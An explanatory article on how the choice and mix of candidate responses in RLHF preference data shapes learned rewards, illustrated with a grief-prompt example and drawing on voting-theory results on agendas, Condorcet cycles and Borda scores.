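# How the set of candidate responses shapes measured human preferences in alignment data

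## What are candidate responses, and how do they become preference data?

Preference data record which of a few responses to a prompt people preferred. Developers use them to tune language models, the systems behind chatbots, towards answers that people like. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that relies on people's feedback instead of a reward function written by an engineer. RLHF is attractive because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at explaining what makes it acceptable (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

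Annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown for a prompt, which form the candidate set. In most projects, language models write these candidates. The candidate distribution is the set of probabilities with which different responses come up for comparison. Survey researchers have known for decades that the answers offered on a questionnaire affect the opinions it finds. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that people who build preference data have largely overlooked the same problem.

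### One prompt from start to finish

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users want a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while others want a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time").

The developer first draws candidate responses from a language model. The model writes a response piece by piece, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield different responses. In temperature sampling, the developer draws each candidate independently, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are. Suppose the developer draws one spiritual and one secular response.

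An annotator then reads both replies and chooses one. The dataset gains a row with the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The annotator is usually not the person who is grieving, and the two may want different things. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn of this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT.

With many such rows the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score, written *r*. The rows contain only choices, so the developer needs an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

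P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If the secular reply scores 1.4 and the spiritual one 0.4, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that the annotator picks the secular reply. Scores of 11.4 and 10.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the annotator picks the secular reply and 1.31 if they pick the spiritual one.

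The formula can fit well on average. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared predicted choices with actual ones. A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments was slightly under-confident.

Finally, the developer tunes the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two replies half the time, and annotators favour the secular one by 60 to 40. The Bradley–Terry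 scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β = 1 the tuned model gives the secular reply 60 percent of the time, but with β = 5 it does so 88 percent of the time, so a moderate majority among annotators can become a much larger one in the chatbot's replies. Because the old probability also matters, a reply that the starting model almost never wrote needs a very large advantage in score before users see much of it.

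Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes the language model on the chosen and rejected responses themselves. DPO depends on the candidates just as much as training a reward model does.

### How annotators compare candidates, and who writes them

In an early format, used by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers saw four texts drawn from one model and chose the best. Reading the prompt takes time, and a choice among four gives more information per reading. However, it doesn't show how the labeler would rank the other three.

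For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors fully rank between four and nine responses per prompt, mostly from OpenAI's own supervised models (models trained on demonstrations written by people). They then split each ranking into every pair it implies, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team therefore kept all the pairs from one ranking together during training.

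For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) data, workers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn, from either the same Anthropic model or two different ones. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons using only their first model. For another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, they used a reward model trained on that first batch to filter the candidates, usually from 16 samples. The first annotators' preferences therefore helped determine which replies later annotators saw.

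*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes data collected in late 2023, with responses from many more sources. Of the 1,500 people who filled in the opening survey, 1,396 chatted with the models. They received up to four replies to their opening message, each from a different model in a pool of 21, and rated every reply on a slider that the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. Ratings can be converted into rankings and pairs, but they cannot be recovered from a ranking. From the second turn on, participants compared two samples from the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues found that these samples were more alike in style and content than the opening replies, and that their ratings were closer together.

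The models behind all four of those collections are now old, but the formats are still used. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered over 40,000 pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, each with replies from two different models in a pool of 17, and asked three to five people to judge each pair. NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 data again in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Annotators also choose among four replies in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. On the first turn, a model writes three of the replies together, with instructions to make them differ in values, and the fourth is an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model.

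OpenAI has also tried candidates that differ by design. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four replies to contentious prompts. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to cover realistic differences of opinion, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues describe the method slightly differently in *CoVal* (2026), a later account of the study. They report that a model first listed points of view on the ideal answer and then wrote a reply for each, and that the researchers picked four at random. OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

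In some recent pipelines, no person chooses between the responses. The training data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote every "chosen" response and a much smaller one wrote every "rejected" response, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The developers had first tried simply using better models to write the candidates, but this brought no gain, probably because, as *Olmo 3* (2025) puts it, the two responses "no longer had meaningful contrast".

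### When annotators disagree

A 60-to-40 split over the grief replies could come about in two ways. People may have heterogeneous preferences, meaning stable differences in which responses they prefer, so that 60 in 100 always want the secular reply and 40 always want the spiritual one. Or the split may be random error, with everyone torn and picking the secular reply six times out of ten. Bradley–Terry training yields the same two scores either way. The difference matters to a developer because a chatbot could serve people better by treating them differently in the first case but not in the second.

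Random error is large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Agreement between different people is similar. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 percent among their labelers, and Bai and colleagues report about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from another, but not every disagreement reflects a difference in values.

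Some common procedures have the opposite flaw. For each pair, Wang and colleagues keep the three judgments that agree most. If even those lie far apart, they drop the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. This is sensible for a coding question. On the grief prompt, with five annotators split three to two, it would delete the two minority judgments.

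To separate error from stable differences between people, researchers need repeated judgments from annotators they can tell apart. The HH data have no annotator identities and only one annotator per prompt. PRISM has identities but also only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment has identities and at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

### Two meanings of "irrelevant alternatives"

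Much of the theory on candidate sets depends on a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which a third option should not affect the comparison between two others. The term refers to two different versions of this requirement.

Kenneth Arrow's version, from voting theory, requires that a group's ranking of *a* against *b* depend only on how each member ranks *a* against *b*. For example, suppose five people rank the replies to the grief prompt after a third is added, a practical one about funeral arrangements. The group uses the Borda count, which gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second.

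- Three people rank secular, spiritual, practical; two rank spiritual, secular, practical. Secular beats spiritual by 8 points to 7.
- The two now move practical above secular. Spiritual beats secular by 7 to 6, though nobody has changed their mind about those two, so the Borda count violates Arrow's IIA.

In the psychologist Duncan Luce's version, the ratio between the probability of choosing *a* and the probability of choosing *b* must stay the same whatever other options are available.

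- Offered two replies, a person picks secular 60 percent of the time and spiritual 40 percent, a ratio of 3 to 2.
- Add a practical reply that this person picks half the time. Luce's IIA permits 30 and 20 percent for the other two, and rules out 20 and 30.

Ziegler and colleagues built Luce's version into their training. In their model, the chance of choosing a response is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four responses, so the ratio between the chances of any two doesn't depend on the other two. With only two responses, the expression reduces to Bradley–Terry.

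Pooled data can break Luce's rule even when every individual is consistent. Suppose 60 people prefer the secular reply and 40 prefer the spiritual one. If we add a second secular reply that half of the 60 like better, each secular reply is the first choice of 30 people, and the spiritual reply is still the first choice of 40. The original secular reply now ranks below the spiritual one, although nobody has changed their preference between those two.

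### Omission, frequency and context

The choice of candidates can affect measured preferences by three routes, and the grief prompt can illustrate each.

An omission effect occurs when a preference goes unmeasured because no candidate expresses it. If both sampled replies are secular and a religious annotator picks the warmer one, the dataset records a preference for warmth but not the annotator's preference for a religious answer. The risk is real, since Zhang and colleagues found that the English responses of 21 models aligned with only 41 percent of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. Omission can occur in every format because every candidate set is finite, and adding candidates helps only if they differ in the relevant way. Some formats let annotators signal that something is missing. PRISM participants could rate all four replies badly, which records dissatisfaction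 but not its cause. HelpSteer3 annotators could mark that neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues removed any pair with such a mark. Participants in OpenAI's study could write their own criteria for a good answer, including ones that no candidate met.

A frequency effect is a change in the learned reward caused by some kinds of response becoming more common while everyone's preferences stay the same. If 60 percent of people rank the three earlier replies secular, spiritual, practical and 40 percent rank them spiritual, practical, secular, the secular reply beats the spiritual one in 60 percent of comparisons. The spiritual reply always beats the practical one, but the secular reply beats it only 60 percent of the time. When 10 percent of the candidates are practical and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, the secular reply gets the highest score, but when 60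 percent are practical, the spiritual reply does. This happens because Bradley–Terry training, in the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning how often they beat a randomly drawn candidate. With only two kinds of reply, the order could not reverse. The effect arises when the developer fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, so it can occur with any of the formats: pairs, choices among four, rankings, or ratings turned into comparisons.

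In a context effect, a person's own choice between two responses changes because of the other responses shown. Someone who picks the secular reply over the spiritual one when shown only those two might pick the spiritual one when a stern sermon is added, because the sermon makes it look mild. This requires at least three candidates on the screen, so it can't happen in the HH and HelpSteer3 pairs or the later turns of PRISM, unless annotators carry impressions over from earlier screens. It can happen in choices among four, full rankings and PRISM's opening turn, but splitting their results into pairs makes it hard to detect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expanded 3,144 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 comparisons, three for each choice, and each comparison looks as if the annotator had seen only two responses.

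## How much power does the choice of options give in voting theory?

Voting theorists use the word agenda for the options that a group votes on and the order in which it votes on them. A person who sets the agenda can sometimes decide the outcome while everybody's preferences stay the same. Three voters and the three replies to the grieving user are enough to show how:

- Voter 1 ranks the replies secular, spiritual, practical.
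- Voter 2 ranks them spiritual, practical, secular.
- Voter 3 ranks them practical, secular, spiritual.

Secular beats spiritual, spiritual beats practical, and practical beats secular, each by two votes to one. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

Suppose a chair first holds a vote between two replies and then a vote between the winner and the third. Whichever reply the chair leaves for the second vote wins. If the first vote is between secular and spiritual, secular wins it and then loses to practical. If it is between spiritual and practical, spiritual wins it and then loses to secular. If it is between practical and secular, practical wins it and then loses to spiritual.

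This assumes that people vote sincerely, backing whichever of the two replies they prefer at each vote. Strategic voters look ahead and sometimes vote differently. When secular meets spiritual first, Voter 1 can see that if secular wins, it will lose the final to practical, which they like least. They do better to vote for spiritual, which would beat practical. According to most of the literature that *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reviews, the agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. But that literature considers only one type of agenda, and the setter has more influence over strategic voters under the other types that real legislatures use.

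### From three options to a whole plane

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that cycles are the normal case once options vary in more than one way. He assumed that policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on parks and spending on roads. At least three voters vote sincerely by majority rule, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal point. He also assumed that every policy loses to some other policy. This usually holds, because a policy is unbeatable only if the voters' ideal points balance around it in every direction, and a small shift in one ideal point is normally enough to upset the balance. Under these assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

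A small example shows how far a series of votes can move policy. Ann wants to spend 10 on parks and 10 on roads, Ben wants 16 and 10, and Cat wants 13 and 15. The chair proposes four policies in turn, and the table shows how far each one is from each voter's preferred budget.

| Policy (parks, roads) | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 12 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| 13, 8.1 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 6.90 |
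| 19, 11.7 | 9.16 | 3.45 | 6.85 |
| 7.3, 18.7 | 9.11 | 12.30 | 6.80 |

Ann and Ben vote to replace the first policy with the second, Ben and Cat replace the second with the third, and Ann and Cat replace the third with the fourth. Yet all three prefer the first policy to the fourth. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to voters with almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. An agenda can then reach virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

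The same example suggests why real committees don't end up at arbitrary outcomes. The winning side gains very little at each step, so the chair has to know everyone's preferences precisely and place each proposal carefully. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that moving a vote towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away, and they expect plausible agendas to end near the centre.

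### Agendas in real committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting, with a few hundred possible fleets still under consideration. They had a chance to shape the agenda and designed it to produce the fleet they preferred, which the club then chose. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) reports this episode and several series of experiments.

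In the agendas Plott and Levine studied, each vote divided the remaining options into two groups rather than setting single options against each other. The committee kept one group and divided it again until one option was left. Someone who ranks three options A, C, B and must choose between {A, B} and {C} can reasonably choose either, since the first group holds both their favourite and their least favourite. Plott and Levine's model assumed that some members vote for the group with their favourite, some vote against the group with their least favourite, and others compare the average value of the two groups. In the experiments, the researchers paid members according to which option won, with different amounts for different members, and used the model to design agendas intended to produce outcomes the researchers had chosen.

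Most of these agendas worked. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) concluded that within some range of circumstances one can "control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda", though Plott and Levine did not know how wide that range was. Members can also respond to a chair in ways the model leaves out. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy) found that committee members traded votes, in coalitions that favoured early proposals, even when a chair controlled the sequence and used it for personal gain.

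### One proposal against a fixed fallback

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the power of someone who has the sole right to make a proposal. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and rejecting it keeps the status quo. A school board that puts its budget to a referendum has this power.

Suppose the budget can be anything from 0 to 100, and voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. The median voter, who has as many voters above them as below, wants 50. If anyone could propose amendments, 50 would win, because it beats every other amount. But suppose the status quo is 20 and only one person, who wants 100, can make a proposal. For the median voter, 20 is 30 too low and 80 is 30 too high, so they are indifferent between the two and prefer anything in between. Everyone who wants more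 than 50 also prefers 79 to 20. The proposer therefore asks for just under 80 and gets it.

The worse the status quo, the more the proposer can get. With a status quo of 45, the proposer can get just under 55, and with a status quo of 0, just under 100. When the status quo is already 60, the median voter rejects any increase and the proposer gains nothing. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) compared laboratory committees under simple majority rule and under closed rules, which limit members' power to amend a proposal. Theory predicts that a committee will choose an outcome that no group entitled to change it would want to change. This prediction was fairly accurate in both cases.

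Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, unlike the chair in a Condorcet cycle, has power even when the majority's preferences are consistent. In their model, the options lie on one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, so majority preferences can't form a cycle. The proposer's power comes entirely from keeping 50 off the ballot.

### Adding, deleting and withdrawing candidates

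In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied elections in which a chair knows every vote and can change who is on the ballot. They asked how much computation the chair would need to make their preferred candidate win.

The chair's power to make a favourite win by choosing the candidates depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, the chair can add candidates who split a rival's support or delete candidates who split the favourite's. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding the right set is NP-hard in both cases, so the known methods can take impractically long when there are many candidates. They also studied a rule that elects a candidate only if it beats every rival head to head. Under that rule, adding candidates can never make a loser win, because each new candidate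 is one more to beat. Deleting candidates is easy, because the chair can remove everyone who beats or ties with the favourite. NP-hardness gives little protection in small elections, though, because with ten possible candidates to add, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations almost instantly.

Candidates can also change the result by dropping out. Suppose 40 voters support Right, 35 support Left and 25 support Green, and all of Green's voters rank Left second. Right wins under plurality, but if Green withdraws, Left wins by 60 to 40. A Green candidate who prefers Left to Right has a reason to withdraw. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton showed in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (2001) that no reasonable voting rule avoids this problem when there are at least three candidates and none of them vote. Any rule that always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks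 first, and never gives a losing candidate a reason to withdraw, must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's ballot alone decides the result.

### What carries over to preference data

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes several differences between elections and RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all, and the outcome is one winner or a few. In RLHF, annotators see only small samples of the unlimited possible responses, and only a few annotators see any given response. The result is a reward model, which must also score responses that nobody has compared.

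The results on vote order apply poorly to annotation. Annotators don't vote in elimination rounds, so a response that loses one comparison stays in the dataset and can win others. They also don't vote on bundles or trade votes. Shuffling the order of the screens changes the pooled data only through any impressions that annotators carry from one screen to the next.

However, the choice of which pairs to compare can have a similar effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when preferences form a Condorcet cycle, the learned reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose annotators divide equally among the three rankings at the start of this section, and the developer compares secular with spiritual and spiritual with practical, but never secular with practical. Secular beats spiritual two-thirds of the time, and spiritual beats practical equally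 often. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly by scoring secular 0.69 above spiritual and spiritual 0.69 above practical. It then predicts that secular would beat practical 80 percent of the time, when it would actually win only a third of the time. By leaving out a different pair, the developer could have put either of the other replies on top, just as the chair could by changing the order of votes. If each pair comes up equally often, all three replies get the same score.

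Temperature sampling doesn't systematically leave out any pair, because any two responses have some chance of being compared. Comparisons are more likely to be missing when developers construct the pairs by rule. In the Olmo 3 pairs that matched a large model's response with a small model's, two responses from the large model were never compared with each other.

Order also matters somewhat when developers collect data in rounds, as Bai and colleagues did when they used their first reward model to filter later candidates. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analysed a loop in which high-scoring responses become more common among the candidates after each round. They proved that the loop is not guaranteed to make cycles rarer, and that it settles only when every response still in use has the same score.

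The results on which options enter transfer better to preference data, partly because they don't require anyone to have a plan. McKelvey's chair has to place each proposal precisely, which random sampling is unlikely to do. But the median voter who sees only 20 and 79 will choose 79 whether a proposer deliberately left out 50 or a language model never wrote it. Similarly, responses can't choose to withdraw as candidates can, but the strategic candidacy theorem still implies that under any non-dictatorial rule of the kind Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton considered, removing a losing option will sometimes change which of the others wins.

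Leaving out an option can do more harm in preference data than in a referendum. Suppose annotators want replies of about 50 words, but the model writes only 20-word and 79-word ones. They choose the 79-word replies, which are slightly closer to 50. In a referendum, the only harm would be an outcome of 79 instead of 50. A reward model, however, also has to score lengths that the annotators never saw. If its score only rises or only falls with length, it will rate a 100-word reply even higher than a 79-word one, although the annotators would prefer 20 words to 100. Adding some 50-word candidates would correct this, but collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't.

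In the earlier example, a language model generated a second secular reply, which split the secular vote. This amounts to control by adding a candidate, with the model in the chair's role. A developer who trains on pairs doesn't count first places, but Bradley–Terry training follows Borda scores, which also depend on which other responses are in the pool.

### How often do preferences over responses form cycles?

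The results about cycles matter for preference data only if cycles are common there. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, showed that if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses to a prompt grows.

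That theorem assumes at least three labelers, who each rank all the responses. Each ranking is an independent random draw from the same Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. The probability that a labeler ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so that no response becomes overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest.

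These assumptions make the result much less alarming than it sounds. "At least one cycle" can mean very few. With three labelers and all rankings equally likely, three given responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6 percent of the time. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so we should expect six or seven cycles, with none in about 94 percent of the sets.

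The cycles in the theorem can also come entirely from small panels. In a large enough population that follows a Luce model with unequal weights, the majority always prefers the response with the higher weight, so there are no cycles, and the logarithms of the weights are the correct Bradley–Terry scores. Three labelers can still produce a cycle by chance, but with unequal weights and a fixed set of responses, adding annotators makes cycles disappear. In the theorem, the number of responses grows, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a theorem about a growing pool of annotators.

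Heterogeneous preferences could produce cycles, as with the three voters above, and adding annotators would not remove them. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent of these populations had a cycle. Real populations are not random draws. If responses differ mainly in length, and everyone has a favourite length, there should be few cycles or none. Cycles could be more common if responses differ in tone, religion and practicality all at once.

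Dong and colleagues looked for related problems in real data. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers and computes a score from the list. A short list can miss differences that people care about, while a longer one captures more of them, including disagreements that no single score can fit. Dong and colleagues proved that a reward model's excess error is the sum of the errors from these two problems. When they lengthened the list using data on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the first error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at a medium length.

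The second kind of error can occur without a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 percent of the time, the majority preferences are consistent. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that A beats C 69 percent of the time, so no set of scores fits all three. The experiments therefore show that one score often fits pooled preferences badly, but not how often majority preferences form cycles.

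Individual judges can also contradict themselves, and language models acting as judges do so fairly often. When *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers to questions, GPT-4o's verdicts contained cycles in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 percent. These cycles occur within one judge's verdicts, whereas a Condorcet cycle arises from combining the preferences of judges who are each consistent.

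To measure majority cycles, researchers would need the same group of people to judge every pair in a set of responses, or to rank the whole set. Most preference datasets don't collect such judgments. Even where Community Alignment has many annotators for one prompt, each picks only a favourite from four replies, so how they would rank the other three is unknown. Until someone measures these cycles, results that depend on them are a weaker guide to preference data than Romer and Rosenthal's result, which doesn't require cycles.

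### Should voting theory guide alignment?

Developers who train on many people's judgments are already combining conflicting preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should do so deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into decisions. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Someone therefore has to choose a rule, and a developer who pools all the comparisons has chosen one without saying so. The paper proposes, among other things, having a jury rank each set of responses, combining the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and training the reward model on the result.

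Dai and Fleisig, writing at about the same time, agreed that the field is useful but warned that its results need adjusting first. Some requirements, such as the one that an option must win if a majority ranks it first, lose their meaning when the goal is to score every possible response. They rewrote others, which can change what counts as meeting them. Their version of the rule that a majority favourite should win compares people's average strength of preference. If two people slightly prefer one response and a third strongly prefers another, the average can favour the second although the majority favours the first.

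Later work supplied mathematics that the position papers lacked. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score each response as a weighted sum of its features. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, they proved that a broad class of training methods can rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the other. Because all responses share the same weights, comparisons between some responses can shift the weights so that the model reverses a unanimous preference between two others. Ge and colleagues also found that training can contradict a consistent majority even when every pair comes up equally often, so a developer can't fix this just by balancing the comparisons.

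*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different way to count the votes. Its rule always picks a response that beats all the others, if there is one, and otherwise picks at random with carefully chosen probabilities. In the three-way cycle above, it would pick each reply a third of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a social choice problem in the strict sense when people's preferences are weighted sums of features. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat the formula that a developer minimises in training as a voting rule, to be checked against the same requirements as any other.

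Most of this work concerns how to combine judgments once the options are fixed. Dong and colleagues object that it usually takes the list of responses as given, even though a reward model's internal representation determines which responses the model can tell apart. How the candidates are chosen also matters, because no voting rule can reveal support for a response that nobody was offered. Conitzer and colleagues consider avoiding this problem by treating every possible response as an option and letting people write the one they would prefer.

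## How does the mix of sampled responses change the learned reward?

How often each response is sampled affects the learned reward even with unlimited data and honest annotators, because Bradley–Terry training averages over the comparisons that the candidate distribution produces. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link between RLHF and Borda scores, assuming that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of a version for any candidate distribution.

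### Why the learned reward follows Borda scores

Take one prompt. Let D(z) be the probability of sampling response z, and let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z. In these terms, the Borda score of y is:

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z), summed over all responses z

If the random candidate happens to be y itself, the comparison counts as a tie, worth one half.

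The theorem assumes that the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from D, has unlimited comparisons, and can give each response any score. Here σ(t) means 1 / (1 + e^−t), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

1. The average penalty in training is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of −D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).
2. At the best scores, the slope of this penalty is zero in every direction. The slope with respect to r(y) is D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].
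3. Setting the slope to zero and dividing by D(y) gives Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)). In words, the win rate that the model predicts for y against a random candidate equals the win rate that y really has.
4. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. So one response gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The proof requires that some set of scores minimizes the training loss. If one response wins every comparison, no such set exists, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores.

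Step 4 also requires every response to be compared against the same mix of alternatives. Temperature sampling from one model ensures this. HelpSteer3 breaks the condition slightly, because its two replies always come from different models, and the Olmo 3 pairs that match a large model with a small one break it completely. The same problem can affect leaderboards, which rank whole models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the ranking may not match the Borda count if some pairs of models are compared more often than others.

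The theorem still applies when training skips the reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda scores, and that this order depends on the candidate distribution even with infinite data.

### A majority that loses its lead

Call the secular reply to the grieving user A, the spiritual reply B and the practical reply C. Suppose 55 percent of people rank them A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B in 55 percent of comparisons and beats C equally often, while B always beats C. With a, b and c as the three shares of the candidate distribution, the Borda scores are:

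- Borda(A) = 0.5a + 0.55b + 0.55c
- Borda(B) = 0.45a + 0.5b + c

Subtracting gives −0.05a − 0.05b + 0.45c, which equals 0.5c − 0.05 because the shares add up to 1. B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10 percent of the samples, even though 55 percent of people prefer A to B. The split of the remaining samples between A and B doesn't affect which of them leads.

| Shares of A, B, C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Difference in learned reward |
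|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, 48%, 4% | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.236 | A ahead of B by 0.12 |
| One third each | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.317 | B ahead of A by 0.53 |

With equal shares, the reward model predicts that 63 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 45 percent do. Tuning can enlarge this error. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and β, the strength of tuning, is 5. The tuned model then writes A about 1.8 times as often as B in the first case, but with equal shares it writes B about 14 times as often as A.

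B could be the right answer, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 percent of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses, which can be bland, over those with both strong support and strong opposition. A developer might want that, but here the choice between the majority's favourite and the compromise depends on how often a language model happened to write about funeral arrangements.

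Some developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it ranks first whatever the mix. In general, if majority preferences have no cycles and the votes identify every majority correctly, the mix can't change the order.

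Small panels often misidentify the majority, though. If three random annotators judge each pair, A wins the vote against B only 57 percent of the time, and B still overtakes A once C passes about 15 percent. Majority labels also discard the size of the minority, so a 55-to-45 split and a 95-to-5 split look the same.

### When the mix does not matter

Suppose instead that one Bradley–Terry model fits the whole population, so that there are true scores u with P(y ≻ z) = σ(u(y) − u(z)) for every pair. Setting r equal to u makes every bracket in step 2 zero, whatever its weight. As long as every response has some chance of being sampled, training recovers the true scores in the limit, up to a constant added to all of them.

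In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed more generally that the training penalty is a constant plus a weighted average of errors, one for each pair that annotators compare. Each error measures how far the predicted choice probability is from the true one, and its weight is how often the pair comes up. If some set of scores fits every pair, all the errors can be zero and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, training fits common pairs more closely by fitting rare ones less closely.

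Even in the favourable case, the mix affects precision. If C makes up 1 percent of samples, only about 200 of 10,000 comparisons include it, and two responses that each make up 1 percent are compared with each other only about once in 5,000 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues found that the amount of data needed depends on how clear-cut the preferences are and on how well the compared pairs connect the responses. If no comparison links two groups of responses, more data of the same kind cannot determine how the scores of one group relate to those of the other.

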